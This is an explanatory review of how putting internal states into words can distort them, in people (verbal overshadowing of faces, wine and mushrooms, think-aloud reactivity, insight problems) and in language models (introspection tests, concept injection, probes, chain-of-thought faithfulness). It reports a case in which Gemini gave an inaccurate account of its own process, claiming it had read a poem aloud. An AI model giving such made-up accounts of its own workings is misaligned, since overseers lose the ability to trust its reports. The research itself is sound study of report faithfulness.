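# When putting an internal state into words distorts it, in people and in language models

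## What a report of an internal state is, and how it can go wrong

A verbal report is a statement about an internal state, such as a memory, a sensation or a step in someone's reasoning. Psychologists have long used such statements as evidence about the mind. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can also produce sentences about themselves, so researchers now ask them about their internal states too. Some researchers train a second system to translate a model's internal state into text. All of these count as verbalising a state, or putting it into words.

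A report of an internal state is faithful if its claims about that state, or about what the state does, are true. Suppose a witness tells a police officer that a robber had a thin face and a scar on his chin. The officer wants to know what the robber looks like, but as a report of the witness's memory, the statement is faithful if it matches what he remembers. If he remembers a scar that the robber never had, he has described his memory correctly and the robber wrongly. If he remembers no scar and mentions one only because another bystander did, he has misdescribed his memory, even if the robber does have a scar and the description helps the police.

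In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The answer listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included a false claim that Gemini had read the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. Other parts are harder to judge. "Thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" could, read generously, refer to activity inside the model that represents features of elephants. To be true, the phrase would have to match some fact about the computation that produced the poem. Comșa and Shanahan think the most likely explanation is that the model was imitating the many accounts in its training text of how people work. They count a self-report as introspective only if it accurately describes an internal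 state and was caused by that state.

The causal requirement matters because a statement can be right for the wrong reason. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as transformer-based because its developers trained it to, not because it inspected its own workings. Comșa and Shanahan contrast the poem with a case where they do find a causal chain. They had an older Gemini model write a sentence about elephants and then judge its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. At a low setting, it wrote a plain fact about the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". The temperature shaped the sentence, which in turn shaped the answer. But anyone reading the sentence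 could have made the same guess, so the example gives no sign of privileged access, which is information about the model's own states that an outsider could not get as reliably with the same effort.

### From a state to words, and what the words do next

The path from a state to a report has four steps, and something different can go wrong at each.

1. A state exists. The witness's brain did a great deal of work to turn light into a face, and to most of that work he has no access. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), no major contemporary philosopher believes that introspection can discover everything in the mind, and early visual processing is a standard exception.
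2. Part of the state becomes available for report. The witness can call the face to mind, though less sharply than he saw it. The fault here is loss of detail, and the vocabulary adds to it, since "thin" fits a great many faces.
3. The speaker chooses words. Pressed about an eye colour he never noticed, the witness may say "brown" because brown is common. This is invention. Psychologists call it confabulation when the speaker has no intent to deceive and presents the statement as something observed.
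4. The words affect what happens next. Having said "thin face", the witness may search a set of photographs for thin faces when he would otherwise have relied on the look of the man. Reactivity is the name for a change in a process, or in its result, that comes from having to report on it.

One fault can lead to another. A speaker who has no access to the state but still has to answer will probably invent something, and the invention may sound more fluent than an honest attempt to describe a half-remembered face. How a report sounds is therefore weak evidence of which fault, if any, produced it.

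Language models follow much the same path. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents evidence that models can report a small set of their internal representations, but not the much larger volume of other processing. Gemini's reading aloud looks like a clear case of invention.

### A true report of a disturbed process

Whether a report is true and whether making it changed the thinking it describes are separate questions, and Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) tested them separately in *The validity of verbal protocols*. A verbal protocol is a record of what people say about their thinking; in a think-aloud protocol, they say it while doing the task. A protocol is veridical if it accurately reflects the underlying process. It can be inaccurate by omission, when people leave out thoughts they had, or by commission, when they report thoughts they never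 had. To test for reactivity, the effect of reporting on the thinking itself, the experimenters compared the accuracy and speed of people who talked with those of people who worked in silence.

Their volunteers solved anagrams, chose between gambles, added three-digit numbers in their heads and completed Raven's matrices, which are grids of figures with one figure missing. Thinking aloud changed accuracy on two of the four tasks but not on Raven's matrices, which therefore appeared safe from reactivity. Late reports on the matrices were still less complete. People who reported only after finishing, with just their answer in front of them, made 74% fewer statements than people who thought aloud.

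Russo and colleagues had no perfect record of anyone's thinking, so they judged the later reports against the think-aloud protocols, whose own accuracy they could not test directly. Waiting until the end did not remove reactivity either. Performance also changed with some of the later reports, perhaps because people knew a report was coming and prepared for it.

A report could describe a mental process accurately even though making the report changed that process. Someone who adds numbers aloud may add worse than she would in silence and yet describe every step correctly. A report could also be false without changing what it describes. A surprise question about a choice already made cannot alter that choice, but the answer can be entirely made up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an extreme case in which a person silently says to herself that she is silently saying "haecceities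 of applesauce". Her report is true only because making it created the state it describes.

Good performance does not show that a report is accurate either. Russo and colleagues point out that most of a protocol could be wrong without changing the person's score, because people are unlikely to misreport the solution itself.

Sometimes the data don't show which of the two faults occurred. To study mind-wandering, psychologists interrupt people during a task and ask whether their thoughts had strayed. Kane, Smeekens and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*, review three studies that varied how often the interruptions came. One found no effect, and in the other two people reported less mind-wandering when the experimenters interrupted more often. The same answers could result if the interruptions kept people's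 minds on the task, which would be reactivity, or if people's minds wandered as much as before but they admitted it less, which would make the reports false.

### What a state contains and what it caused

People may be right about what is on their minds and wrong about how it got there or what it led to. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who are famous for doubting verbal reports, accepted in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that a person knows what he is attending to and what he currently feels, and knows it better than an observer could. They denied that he has the same access to the processes behind his judgements and behaviour.

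They use intermediate results to explain why people overlook the difference. An acquaintance told them he knew exactly how he had just remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. He may well have thought of his uncle first, but that thought is just another content, and it doesn't explain how the uncle's name came to mind.

Later researchers have built this distinction into their methods. Kane and colleagues argue that questions about *what* a person was thinking should avoid the biases that affect questions about *why*. They worry about surveys that ask whether someone's mind wandered on purpose, because that wording asks about a cause in what looks like a question about content. Philosophers still dispute how far the original doubt extends. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) discusses Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment,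 in which shoppers explained their choice of stockings. It argues that sceptical readings have failed to identify what introspection is properly about.

The two sorts of claim also need different tests. Testing a claim about content means finding out what the state held, while testing a claim about cause means finding out what would have happened if the state had been absent or different. Both are hard to do with a person. With a language model, an experimenter can record the internal state in full and then alter it, but still has to work out what the recorded numbers mean.

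### What an internal state is in a language model

Most of today's large language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token's position, a transformer maintains a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which at first encodes little more than which token is there. The model's layers then update this list one after another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading from the stream, computing something and adding the result back in. The added information stays there unless a later layer removes it.

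The list of numbers at one layer and one position is called an activation, which is what "internal state" usually means for a model. OLMo 3 32B, whose makers have published its weights from every stage of training, has 64 layers, and each activation has 5,120 numbers. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the activation at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token using those scores, adds it to the text and runs again to get the next one.

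Information moves between positions through attention. In Elhage and colleagues' account, an attention head, one of several parallel units within a layer, reads from the residual stream of one token and writes to that of another. In models of this kind, it reads only from the current and earlier positions. The states at earlier positions therefore do not change when later tokens arrive, which *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) presents as a formal proposition.

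Describing a face might alter a witness's memory of it, whereas a model that describes an earlier activation leaves that activation unchanged. Reactivity in a model can therefore affect only later states. The words of the report join the text, and the model can use them when it computes every later position. If the instruction to report comes before the task, it may also affect all the states that follow.

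Attention also lets a model's later answer use information the model computed at the positions of the earlier text, in addition to the words themselves. The architecture therefore permits a model to report on its earlier states, but experiments are needed to determine whether a given model does so.

Many of those experiments use steering, in which the experimenter adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs:

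$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes one way to find a direction, which is to run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as one about love and one about hate, and subtract the second activation from the first. Adding the difference to the model's activations as it generates later text should push that text towards love. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that the probability of the concept in the output follows an S-shaped curve as $\alpha$ grows. Researchers call the procedure concept injection when they steer a model and then ask it to notice the change.

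A related experiment shows what a lack of access can look like in a model. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations of one of them, and asked which sentence had been altered. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to find the altered sentence from the activation at the position where the model would answer. Early in OLMo's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, so the activation already contained the location. The model's own answers were right only 11.1% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. In the released base model, its answers were right 89.6% of the time.

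The result depends heavily on the set-up, though. When the experimenters added the vector at layer 6 instead of the first layer, the released model's accuracy fell to 37.7%. A probe could also beat chance on a network with random, untrained weights, so a readable trace is weak evidence that a state is available for report. To be available for report, a state must be available to whatever produces the words. A probe cannot establish this, because its success does not show that the model uses the same trace when it answers correctly.

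### Three things people call a model's report

Researchers apply the word "report" to three rather different outputs of language models.

The most familiar kind of report is an answer to a question about the model itself, like Gemini's account of its poem. Such an answer has to depend on the model's internal state and also be about it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model relies on its hidden states to judge whether a text is positive or negative, but nobody considers this introspection, because the judgment is about the text. Even an answer that is about the model's state may reflect less knowledge of that state than it seems to. In the paper's tests, models often mistook an unusual prompt for tampering with their activations, as if they could detect only that something was odd.

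A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Most of it is about the problem, and a line of arithmetic is not a claim about activations. It becomes a report when a reader assumes that the written steps are the ones that led to the answer. Comșa and Shanahan compare it to the inner monologue people describe, and note that a claim to have adjusted a poem's wording might make sense for a model that reasons this way before responding, which the Gemini model they tested did not do. The obvious human parallel is thinking aloud, but a person can usually do the task silently too. A model's written steps are input to everything it writes after them, so their effect on the answer is the reason for writing them rather than a side effect.

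Finally, a second model can describe the first one's activations. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) contrasts training an external explainer on another model's hidden states with its own method, which trains a model to explain itself, for example by stating how active a particular neuron was at the word "hello". An external explainer can work from a copy of the activations, so it doesn't affect the original process unless someone feeds the description back in. But it is no less prone to invention, since it may itself be a language model and can draw on its own training to write a plausible sentence that the activations don't support.

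## Why describing a face or a taste can harm memory of it

A witness who describes a robber draws on the same memory he will later need to recognise the man, and describing him might change that memory or the way the witness uses it. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, found that people who had put a face into words were worse at recognising it afterwards, even though going over something usually helps people remember it. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing, and the term now covers worse recognition of anything seen, heard or tasted after describing it.

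### The robbery video

In the first of the 1990 experiments, volunteers watched a 44-second video of a staged bank robbery and then spent 20 minutes on an unrelated task. Half of them then wrote a description of the robber, while the other half listed US states and their capitals. Finally, everyone looked at photographs of eight people, including the robber, and either chose one as the robber or chose no one.

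Seventeen of the 44 people who had described him chose correctly (39%), compared with 28 of the 44 who had listed capitals (64%). The 25% drop that psychologists usually quote is the difference between those percentages, but the describers made 39% fewer correct identifications than the control group.

In another experiment in the series, people described the robber as soon as the video ended, then did the unrelated task for 10 minutes. Eighteen of the 37 describers chose correctly, against 27 of the 38 controls, a gap of 22 percentage points. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from less than 1 point to 44. In the same series, describing a colour, which is also hard to put into words, made people worse at recognising it.

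The sixth experiment tested whether the visual memory was still there. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino (1997) explain that people trying to recognise a picture may reach an accurate visual memory before they reach a version biased by their own words. If so, people who have to answer quickly should rely more on the visual memory, and having described the picture should harm their recognition less. Limiting the time for recognition did reduce the harm. This suggests that the words compete with the original memory but do not erase it, which is why "overshadowing" is a good name. However, this interpretation assumes that the visual memory comes first. The time limit may instead have helped by leaving people no time to inspect the face feature by feature.

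### Thirty-one laboratories and a mistake in the protocol

Some later experiments found a smaller effect than the original, some found none, and a few found that describing a face helped. A 2001 meta-analysis by Meissner and Brigham put the average drop in correct identifications at about 12 percentage points. That estimate may be too high. A later check found more statistically significant results in this literature than such small samples should have produced, which suggests that nonsignificant results had gone unpublished.

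Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, therefore repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories, each of which registered its plans before collecting data. Schooler supplied the original video, photographs and instructions. One group had five minutes to describe the robber, including "all of his different facial features", with a reminder after three minutes to keep going, while the control group listed countries and capitals. The analysis covered only White students aged 18 to 25, because the robber was White and the effect seems to be weaker for faces of another race. The laboratories assigned people to the two conditions individually, whereas the 1990 experiments had assigned whole groups.

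The organisers meant to copy the first 1990 experiment, but their protocol put the tasks in the wrong order. Participants described the robber straight after the video and then spent 20 minutes on a crossword. One laboratory noticed the error, and before anyone had analysed the results, the organisers planned a second round with the crossword first. Twenty-two of the laboratories took part.

In the first round, when the description came immediately, accuracy among the 3,727 participants fell by 4.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2), from about 55% to 51%. In the second round, when it came after 20 minutes, accuracy among the 2,055 participants fell by 16.3 points (12.1 to 20.5), from about 54% to 38%. All 22 laboratories in the second round found a drop, ranging from 1 to 29 points.

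The second round matches the famous experiment, so its 16-point gap is the fair one to compare with the original 25. The first round is closest to the experiment with the immediate description, though its crossword lasted 20 minutes and the original task only 10. The gap was 22 points in that experiment and only 4 in the first round, which was too small for any one laboratory to detect. Every laboratory's own confidence interval in the first round included zero, and ten of the 31 found that describers did slightly better. Simply counting significant results would have made the first round look like a clear failure to replicate.

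In the commentary *Turning the Lens*, Schooler (2014) accepted that small early studies tend to overestimate an effect. But he also said he suspected that something less conventional makes effects shrink over time, because he had often found a new effect easier to get at first than later. The ordinary explanation seems sufficient here. An experiment with 44 people in each group is likely to reach significance only if it happens to find a large difference, and subtle changes in timing clearly matter too.

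### Which delay does the damage

Moving the crossword changed two intervals. In the second round, people waited longer between seeing the robber and describing him, and then went straight from the description to the line-up. Alogna and colleagues could not tell which change mattered, and the answer is important to the police. Witnesses rarely see a line-up immediately after giving a description, so if the harm wears off within minutes, it has little practical importance. But they often give a description some time after the crime, so many real identifications could suffer if describing a face is harmful because of the wait beforehand.

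In *Nonlinear effect amplification*, Protzko, Lundmark and colleagues (2023) tested intermediate delays between the video and the writing task. They showed the same video online to 4,501 American adults, who then did Sudoku puzzles for 5, 10, 15 or 20 minutes before writing. The time from video to line-up was about the same for everyone. Describers and controls did equally well after a 5-minute delay and differed by about 1 point after 10 minutes. Describers did 7 points worse than controls after 15 minutes and 6 points worse after 20. In a second study of 3,174 people, describers did 3 points worse after 11 minutes, 5 points worse after 12.5 minutes and 8 points worse after 14 minutes.

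People in the 14-minute condition saw the line-up immediately after writing, while those in the 15-minute condition did another five minutes of puzzles first. The harm was nearly the same in both, which suggests that the wait before the description is the cause. But in an older experiment by Finger and Pezdek (1999), a delay between the description and the line-up weakened the effect, so both intervals may matter.

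Protzko and colleagues also propose that vulnerability rises sharply between 12 and 14 minutes, so a witness could safely describe a suspect 5 to 10 minutes after a crime. This is hard to accept on their data. Each estimate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the 1-point drop at 10 minutes is compatible with a true drop of 6 or 7. The sharp rise comes from fitting a curve to seven such estimates. Alogna and colleagues also found a small drop with no wait. A gradual increase over the first 15 minutes would produce much the same results.

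In the pilot work for these studies, the effect also depended on the device, which nobody had predicted. It appeared when people used desktop computers but not when they used phones or tablets. Writing for one minute harmed memory about as much as writing for five.

### Poorer memory or greater caution

People who describe a face may make fewer correct identifications because they become more cautious, not because their memory gets worse. Clare and Lewandowsky proposed in 2004 that trying to describe a face may make people notice how little they remember, which may then make them reluctant to choose anybody. If caution explains the whole drop, describers should do better than other people when the culprit is missing from the line-up, because they will more often refuse to pick an innocent person. They should do no worse when everyone must pick a face. Clare and Lewandowsky found both results.

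The replication contains a hint of the same pattern. Among people who failed to identify the robber, describers were more likely to say he was not present and less likely to pick the wrong man. The share who picked the wrong man was 12 percentage points lower among describers in the first round and 15 points lower in the second.

But the robber was in every line-up, and Mickes and Wixted (2015) pointed out in *On the Applied Implications of the "Verbal Overshadowing Effect"* that this design cannot show whether witnesses remembered him less well or were less willing to choose anyone. A witness who refuses every line-up will never identify the culprit, even if his memory is perfect. To measure his memory, an experimenter also has to know how often he would choose an innocent person, which requires line-ups without the culprit.

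Signal detection theory, a standard way of separating these two things, makes the point precisely. In the simplest case a witness sees one photograph and says whether it shows the culprit. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the proportion of people who say yes to the culprit, $F$ is the proportion who say yes to an innocent person, and $z$ converts each proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Greater caution lowers both $H$ and $F$, and $d'$ can stay where it was. If people have become worse at telling the two faces apart, $d'$ falls.

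Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes (2018), in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, ran the missing test with the original video. In two experiments people saw a six-person line-up, and in two others they saw a single photograph, which American police call a showup. Half of the tests left the culprit out. People wrote immediately after the video in one experiment of each pair, and 20 minutes after it in the other.

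| Test | When people wrote | Participants | Chose the culprit (described / control) | Chose an innocent suspect (described / control) | Ability to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line-up | At once | 717 | 52% / 49% | 9% / 11% | No significant difference |
| Line-up | After 20 minutes | 770 | 38% / 62% | 7% / 9% | Worse after describing |
| Single photograph | At once | 1,197 | 57% / 65% | 18% / 29% | No significant difference |
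| Single photograph | After 20 minutes | 1,196 | 43% / 68% | 17% / 25% | Worse after describing |

The single-photograph experiments show that correct identifications alone can be misleading. People who described the robber at once recognised him 8 points less often than the controls did, but they also accused innocent people 11 points less often. Putting these rates into the formula gives a $d'$ of about 1.1 for describers and 0.9 for controls, so the describers' memory was, if anything, slightly better. After the 20-minute wait, the same calculation gives about 0.8 for describers and 1.1 for controls.

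Wilson and colleagues plotted correct choices against false ones at every level of confidence and measured the area under the curve. A larger area means that people are better at telling the guilty from the innocent, however cautious they are. Describing the face made people more cautious in all four experiments. After a delay, it also made them worse at telling the faces apart.

Caution about picking a face therefore explains part of the effect, and perhaps all of it when people describe the face right after seeing it. But caution does not easily explain several older results. *Why do words hurt?*, a review by Chin and Schooler (2008), reports that two other research teams found harm even when participants had to choose a face. The sixth experiment of 1990 also offered no "not present" option.

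Protzko and colleagues tried to measure how much of the drop was due to caution by excluding everyone who had answered "not present". At 15 minutes, caution accounted for only about 10% of the drop. At 20 minutes, it accounted for all of the drop when people had written for five minutes, but 21% when they had written for one. These swings are probably noise, since it is hard to think of a mechanism that would produce them. Because Protzko and colleagues' line-ups always included the robber, the experiments by Wilson and colleagues are better evidence that a delayed description makes recognition itself worse.

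A judge or juror also needs to know how far to trust an identification that a witness has made. Wilson and colleagues calculated what proportion of the suspects identified with high confidence were guilty. With line-ups and a delayed description, the figure was 91% for describers and 95% for controls, but the difference was not significant. With single photographs, it was 87% for both. Describers were less likely to identify the culprit, but when they were confident, their identifications were nearly as reliable as those of controls. A witness's confidence was a much better guide to the suspect's guilt than whether the witness had given a description.

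### How words could get in the way of a face

Describing a face may make recognition worse as well as more cautious. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler thought recognition gets worse because people later confuse their memory of the words with their memory of the face. They may look for the "thin face" they wrote about, even if the real one was only a little thin. If the harm comes from the content of the description, a bad description should do more damage than a good one.

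Some evidence supports this. Chin and Schooler describe an experiment in which Meissner, Brigham and Kelley made people fill 25 lines with description, even if they had to guess, and these people showed the strongest overshadowing. Finger and Pezdek used a long, detailed interview, which led people to give more wrong details, and the wrong details predicted poorer recognition. In both cases, inventing details seems to have harmed memory. But the difficulty of filling 25 lines may instead have convinced people that they remembered the face badly, which would again make them cautious.

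The content of the descriptions could also explain why delay matters. In Wilson and colleagues' experiments, people who described the robber immediately used more words for features that set him apart from the other faces, such as his chin, cheeks or brow, than people who wrote after 20 minutes. Both groups were about equally likely to mention features that everyone in the line-up shared, such as being white and male. The researchers then gave each of 128 students who had never seen the video one description and asked them to find the robber among eight faces. Fourteen percent of students who read an immediate description identified him, compared with 3% of those who read a delayed one.

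A witness who relies on his own delayed description would therefore do worse than one who relies on an immediate one. But the numbers are small, about nine correct choices against two. Even the immediate descriptions were barely better than guessing, which would be right one time in eight. People who wrote at once may also have relied less on their descriptions by the time they saw the line-up.

Other results are hard to explain by the content of the words. Several studies found no link between how well people described a face and how well they recognised it. Dodson, Johnson and Schooler (1997) showed people a man's face and a woman's face and had them describe only one, and recognition of both got worse. Westerman and Larsen (1997) found that describing a car harmed memory for a face. In experiments by Brown and Lloyd-Jones, people saw 13 faces and described only the last, yet they became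 worse at recognising the other 12, for which there was no description to replace the image.

This led researchers to suggest that describing a face changes how people look at faces in general. People normally recognise a face as a whole but describe it part by part. A witness who has just spent five minutes describing eyes, nose and chin may inspect the photographs in the same way. On this account, the visual memory is intact, but the witness uses a poor method to consult it. If so, describing one face should also impair recognition of faces the witness never described, and the impairment should fade once something restores the witness's usual way of looking.

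Macrae and Lewis found a similar effect without any description. They showed people the robbery video and then large letters made up of many small ones, such as a big S built from little j's. Compared with a control group who read an unrelated text, people who named the small letters were worse at identifying the robber, and people who named the large letters were better. Fallshore and Schooler (1995) found no overshadowing for faces of another race, which people tend to examine feature by feature anyway. Finger (2002) found that the harm disappeared when people listened to music or worked on a maze between the description and the test.

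The small effect in the first round of the replication also fits this account, since a 20-minute crossword leaves plenty of time to recover. The account explains less well why the wait *before* a description should matter. It also doesn't easily explain experiments on mental imagery, in which people who name pictures while first looking at them are later worse at rotating them in their heads. These people were already using words when they first saw the pictures, so they made no later switch from looking to talking.

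In 2008 Chin and Schooler noted that surprisingly little research had tried to measure the shift in processing directly. They suggested giving people the letter puzzle after a description to see whether they noticed the small letters more. They thought different mechanisms probably operate in different situations, and later evidence gives little reason to choose only one. Caution appears in most experiments that can detect it. The harm also spreads to faces people haven't described, which suggests a change in how they look at faces. Forcing people to guess does damage too, which suggests that particular wrong words can also matter.

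### Wine, mushrooms and the gap between skill and vocabulary

Researchers have reported verbal overshadowing for voices, music, abstract figures and wine. People can often tell two examples of these apart without being able to say how, which suggests that describing something should harm memory most where perceptual skill exceeds vocabulary. Researchers have also reported related effects in tasks that depend more on thinking than on memory, such as insight problems.

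In 1996, Melcher and Schooler had people taste a wine, either describe it or do something else, and then try to pick it out from others. Describing the wine harmed recognition only among regular drinkers without training. These drinkers had learned to notice differences that they could not express, so their descriptions left out most of what would have helped them. Trained experts had the words for what they tasted. People who did not drink wine had few words, but they probably noticed little that they needed words for.

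These groups may have differed in other ways, because researchers can't randomly assign people to years of drinking wine. Melcher and Schooler (2004) therefore trained volunteers who knew nothing about mushrooms. Some practised telling mushrooms apart by eye, while others learned concepts for classifying them. Describing a mushroom made the first group worse at recognising it later, but tended to help the second group. Ryan and Schooler (1998) found a matching pattern with faces, where describing a face did the most harm to people who scored well on a separate face recognition test but had lower school or college grades. Grades are a crude measure of verbal ability, so the mushroom study is better evidence.

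Chin and Schooler present the wine and mushroom results as support for the idea that inaccurate words interfere with memory, but they point out that a change in processing explains the results equally well. People who practice identifying mushrooms by eye may learn to see each one as a whole, which clashes with describing it in parts, whereas learning concepts teaches people to look at the parts from the start. The skill gap therefore helps predict when describing something will harm memory of it, but it does not show which explanation is correct.

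The mushroom result is one of several cases in which words help. A description should be useful whenever it distinguishes the target from the alternatives. A witness who notes a scar will do well if only one man in the line-up has one. Brown and Lloyd-Jones had earlier found harm that spread across a dozen faces, but in 2005 they reported that describing faces can improve people's ability to tell them apart under some conditions. Brown, Brandimonte and colleagues tested both descriptions and names in *When do words hurt?* (2014) and found that the demands of the final memory test can change or even reverse the effect. In work on mental imagery, Brandimonte and Collina found that showing people their own labels again just before the task improved performance, apparently by bringing back the visual memory that the labels had accompanied.

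Monzel, Handlogten and Reuter (2024), in *No verbal overshadowing in aphantasia*, tested whether the effect requires a mental image. They compared 61 people with aphantasia, who cannot form mental pictures, with 70 controls. Describing what they had seen harmed recognition in the controls but not in the people with aphantasia. This may be because people with aphantasia have no image for the words to compete with. But the groups were about the size of those in a single laboratory of the replication, where estimates of the same effect ranged from 1 to 29 points across laboratories, so chance could easily hide a real effect in a group of 61.

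## When thinking aloud changes what people think, choose or feel

A witness remembers a face as a picture, so he has to find words to describe it. But someone doing a sum or planning a journey is often thinking in words already, and saying them aloud might change nothing. Ericsson and Simon (1980) built a theory on this possibility in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They objected that psychologists dismissed what people said about their thinking as mere introspection, yet accepted the same people's spoken answers as hard data. They argued that both kinds of statement need an account of how the person comes to make them.

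### What people have ready to say

In Ericsson and Simon's model, people can voice only what is in short-term memory, which holds the few things they are attending to, perhaps four at a time. They must first retrieve anything else from long-term memory. A woman multiplying 17 by 45 in her head holds the 7, then a carried 3, then the partial product 315, and she can say each of these aloud. If she adds 3 and 4, she remembers that the answer is 7, so she has no steps to report. Once practice makes a skill automatic, its intermediate results no longer pass through short-term memory, so an expert may have less to say than a beginner.

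How much speaking disturbs the task then depends on how much extra work the speaker has to do.

| Level | What the speaker does | Example | Predicted effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voices thoughts that are already in words | Saying the part-products of a multiplication | None |
| 2 | Finds words for images or other non-verbal thoughts, without adding to them | Naming the shapes on a slide | Slower, but otherwise much the same |
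| 3 | Explains, infers, or picks out one kind of thought to report | Giving a reason for each move in a puzzle | The thinking itself may change |

Karpf tested the second level in 1973. He had people work out which feature of a pair of letters, such as size or colour, was the one that counted. Forty people thought aloud and 20 worked in silence. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, but those who thought aloud took about 50% longer.

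For the third level, Ericsson and Simon rely on experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. Gagné and Smith (1962) found that people who had to state a reason for each move needed fewer moves and did better on a harder version afterwards. Wilder and Harvey (1971) found that giving reasons silently reduced the number of moves just as much as giving them aloud. So looking for a reason changed how people played, whether or not they spoke.

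The theory's weak point is that its predictions depend on knowing what people attend to when they work in silence, which is usually what the researcher is trying to find out. Ericsson and Simon suggest turning this into an advantage by treating any change in performance as a clue to how people do the task. That's reasonable if the theory is already well established. But it also makes the theory hard to refute, because whenever talking changes performance, one can conclude that the task involved something people don't normally attend to. The most useful tests are therefore those where someone predicted the result in advance.

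### An average of zero, and what it can hide

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who reported their thinking during a task with people who did the same task in silence. Plain thinking aloud had an average correlation with accuracy of −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing scored higher than the silent groups. All kinds of reporting tended to make people slower. These results are close to what the theory predicts, although Ericsson, one of its two inventors, helped run the analysis.

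An average effect near zero could mean that thinking aloud rarely does anything, or that it helps with some tasks and hurts with others. Russo and colleagues found both help and harm in a 1989 experiment. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when people chose between gambles and lowered it by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers in their heads, for an average gain of 3 points.

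They had also worked out the theory's predictions for each task beforehand, and these did badly. The theory implied that thinking aloud would not affect choices between gambles, since people were multiplying numbers and could simply say them. It also implied a risk for Raven's matrices, since people had to find words for patterns of shapes, but accuracy there did not change significantly. The theory can more easily explain why people did worse at addition, because Ericsson and Simon had warned in 1984 that talking could stop people from rehearsing numbers they need to remember, and adding three numbers at once requires a lot of rehearsal. Thinking aloud also lengthened all four tasks, by 7% for addition and the matrices, 22% for gambles and 44% for anagrams.

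Russo and colleagues suspect that thinking aloud made people more accurate on gambles because they put in more effort. Multiplying a probability by a payoff is tedious, and people working silently can settle for a rough comparison. With an experimenter listening, they may have felt obliged to do the calculation. This explanation fits the finding that gambles were the only case in the study where people became both significantly slower and significantly more accurate. If it is right, having a listener changed people's thinking more than putting it into words did.

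However, only six people did each task under each condition, and the six who talked through the gambles were different people from the six who chose in silence. A couple of people who were quick at multiplication in one group could produce much of a 20-point difference. The study is good evidence that researchers should check for reactivity in each new task, but weaker evidence about which tasks are reactive.

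Age may matter too. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) describes experiments in which Fox and Charness (2010) had younger and older adults think aloud without explaining anything. The older adults did better on Raven's matrices when they thought aloud, but the younger ones didn't, which agrees with the lack of change among Russo's students. Thinking aloud didn't change the older adults' scores on other tasks, including mental multiplication. A blog post that quotes the study's abstract, *Thinking Aloud Can Make You Smarter* (2010), gives the gains on the matrices as 0.73 and 0.92 standard deviations in two experiments. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so the smaller gain equals the study's headline figure of 11 IQ points.

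The gain appeared on one test, while older people were talking, so we can't conclude that talking makes them more intelligent. The second experiment had only 30 people, but the effect appeared twice, on a task where, under the 1980 theory, talking should do little more than slow people down. Fox and Charness tested whether talking helps older people ignore irrelevant information and found no evidence that it does, so the cause remains unknown.

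### Problems that need a sudden idea

In a well-known puzzle, a man dies in a car crash and his injured son arrives at a hospital, where the doctor recognises the boy as their own child. The doctor is the boy's mother. People who get stuck have assumed that the doctor is a man, and the solution usually comes to them all at once. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, suspected that such insights depend on a memory search that people cannot observe. If so, talking might keep people's attention on the thoughts they can put into words and make the right idea less likely to come to mind.

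In their first experiment, the researchers interrupted students two minutes into each of six insight problems. For the next 90 seconds, some students wrote down how they had been trying to solve the problem, while others did a crossword. The writers solved 36% of the problems and the crossword group solved 46%. In a second experiment with 123 students, the figures were 37% and 48%. A third group worked without a break and solved 51%, so the crossword group's advantage over the writers did not come from resting.

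These results posed little challenge to Ericsson and Simon's theory, because the students had to recall and describe their strategies. In the next two experiments, which challenged the theory more, Schooler and colleagues used the standard think-aloud instructions, which tell people to say whatever crosses their mind and not to plan what to say. People who talked solved fewer insight problems than silent people but did about as well on ordinary logical problems of similar difficulty. In the fourth experiment, the gap was 35 percentage points for insight problems and less than 2 points for logical problems. If talking had simply used up attention, or if the experimenter's presence had made people nervous, those who talked should have done worse on the logical problems too.

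The fourth experiment also tested whether people who talked were just reluctant to abandon an approach they had already described. Half of the students were told that they might be stuck in the wrong approach and should try another. Among these students, the talkers' success rate was still 22 points lower on insight problems, and now it was also 29 points lower on logical ones. Schooler and colleagues suggest that the hint made students search their memories for a trick in every problem. This is plausible, but they also considered it possible that students would ignore the hint on logical problems, so the result does not confirm a firm prediction. Each student also had only three problems of each kind.

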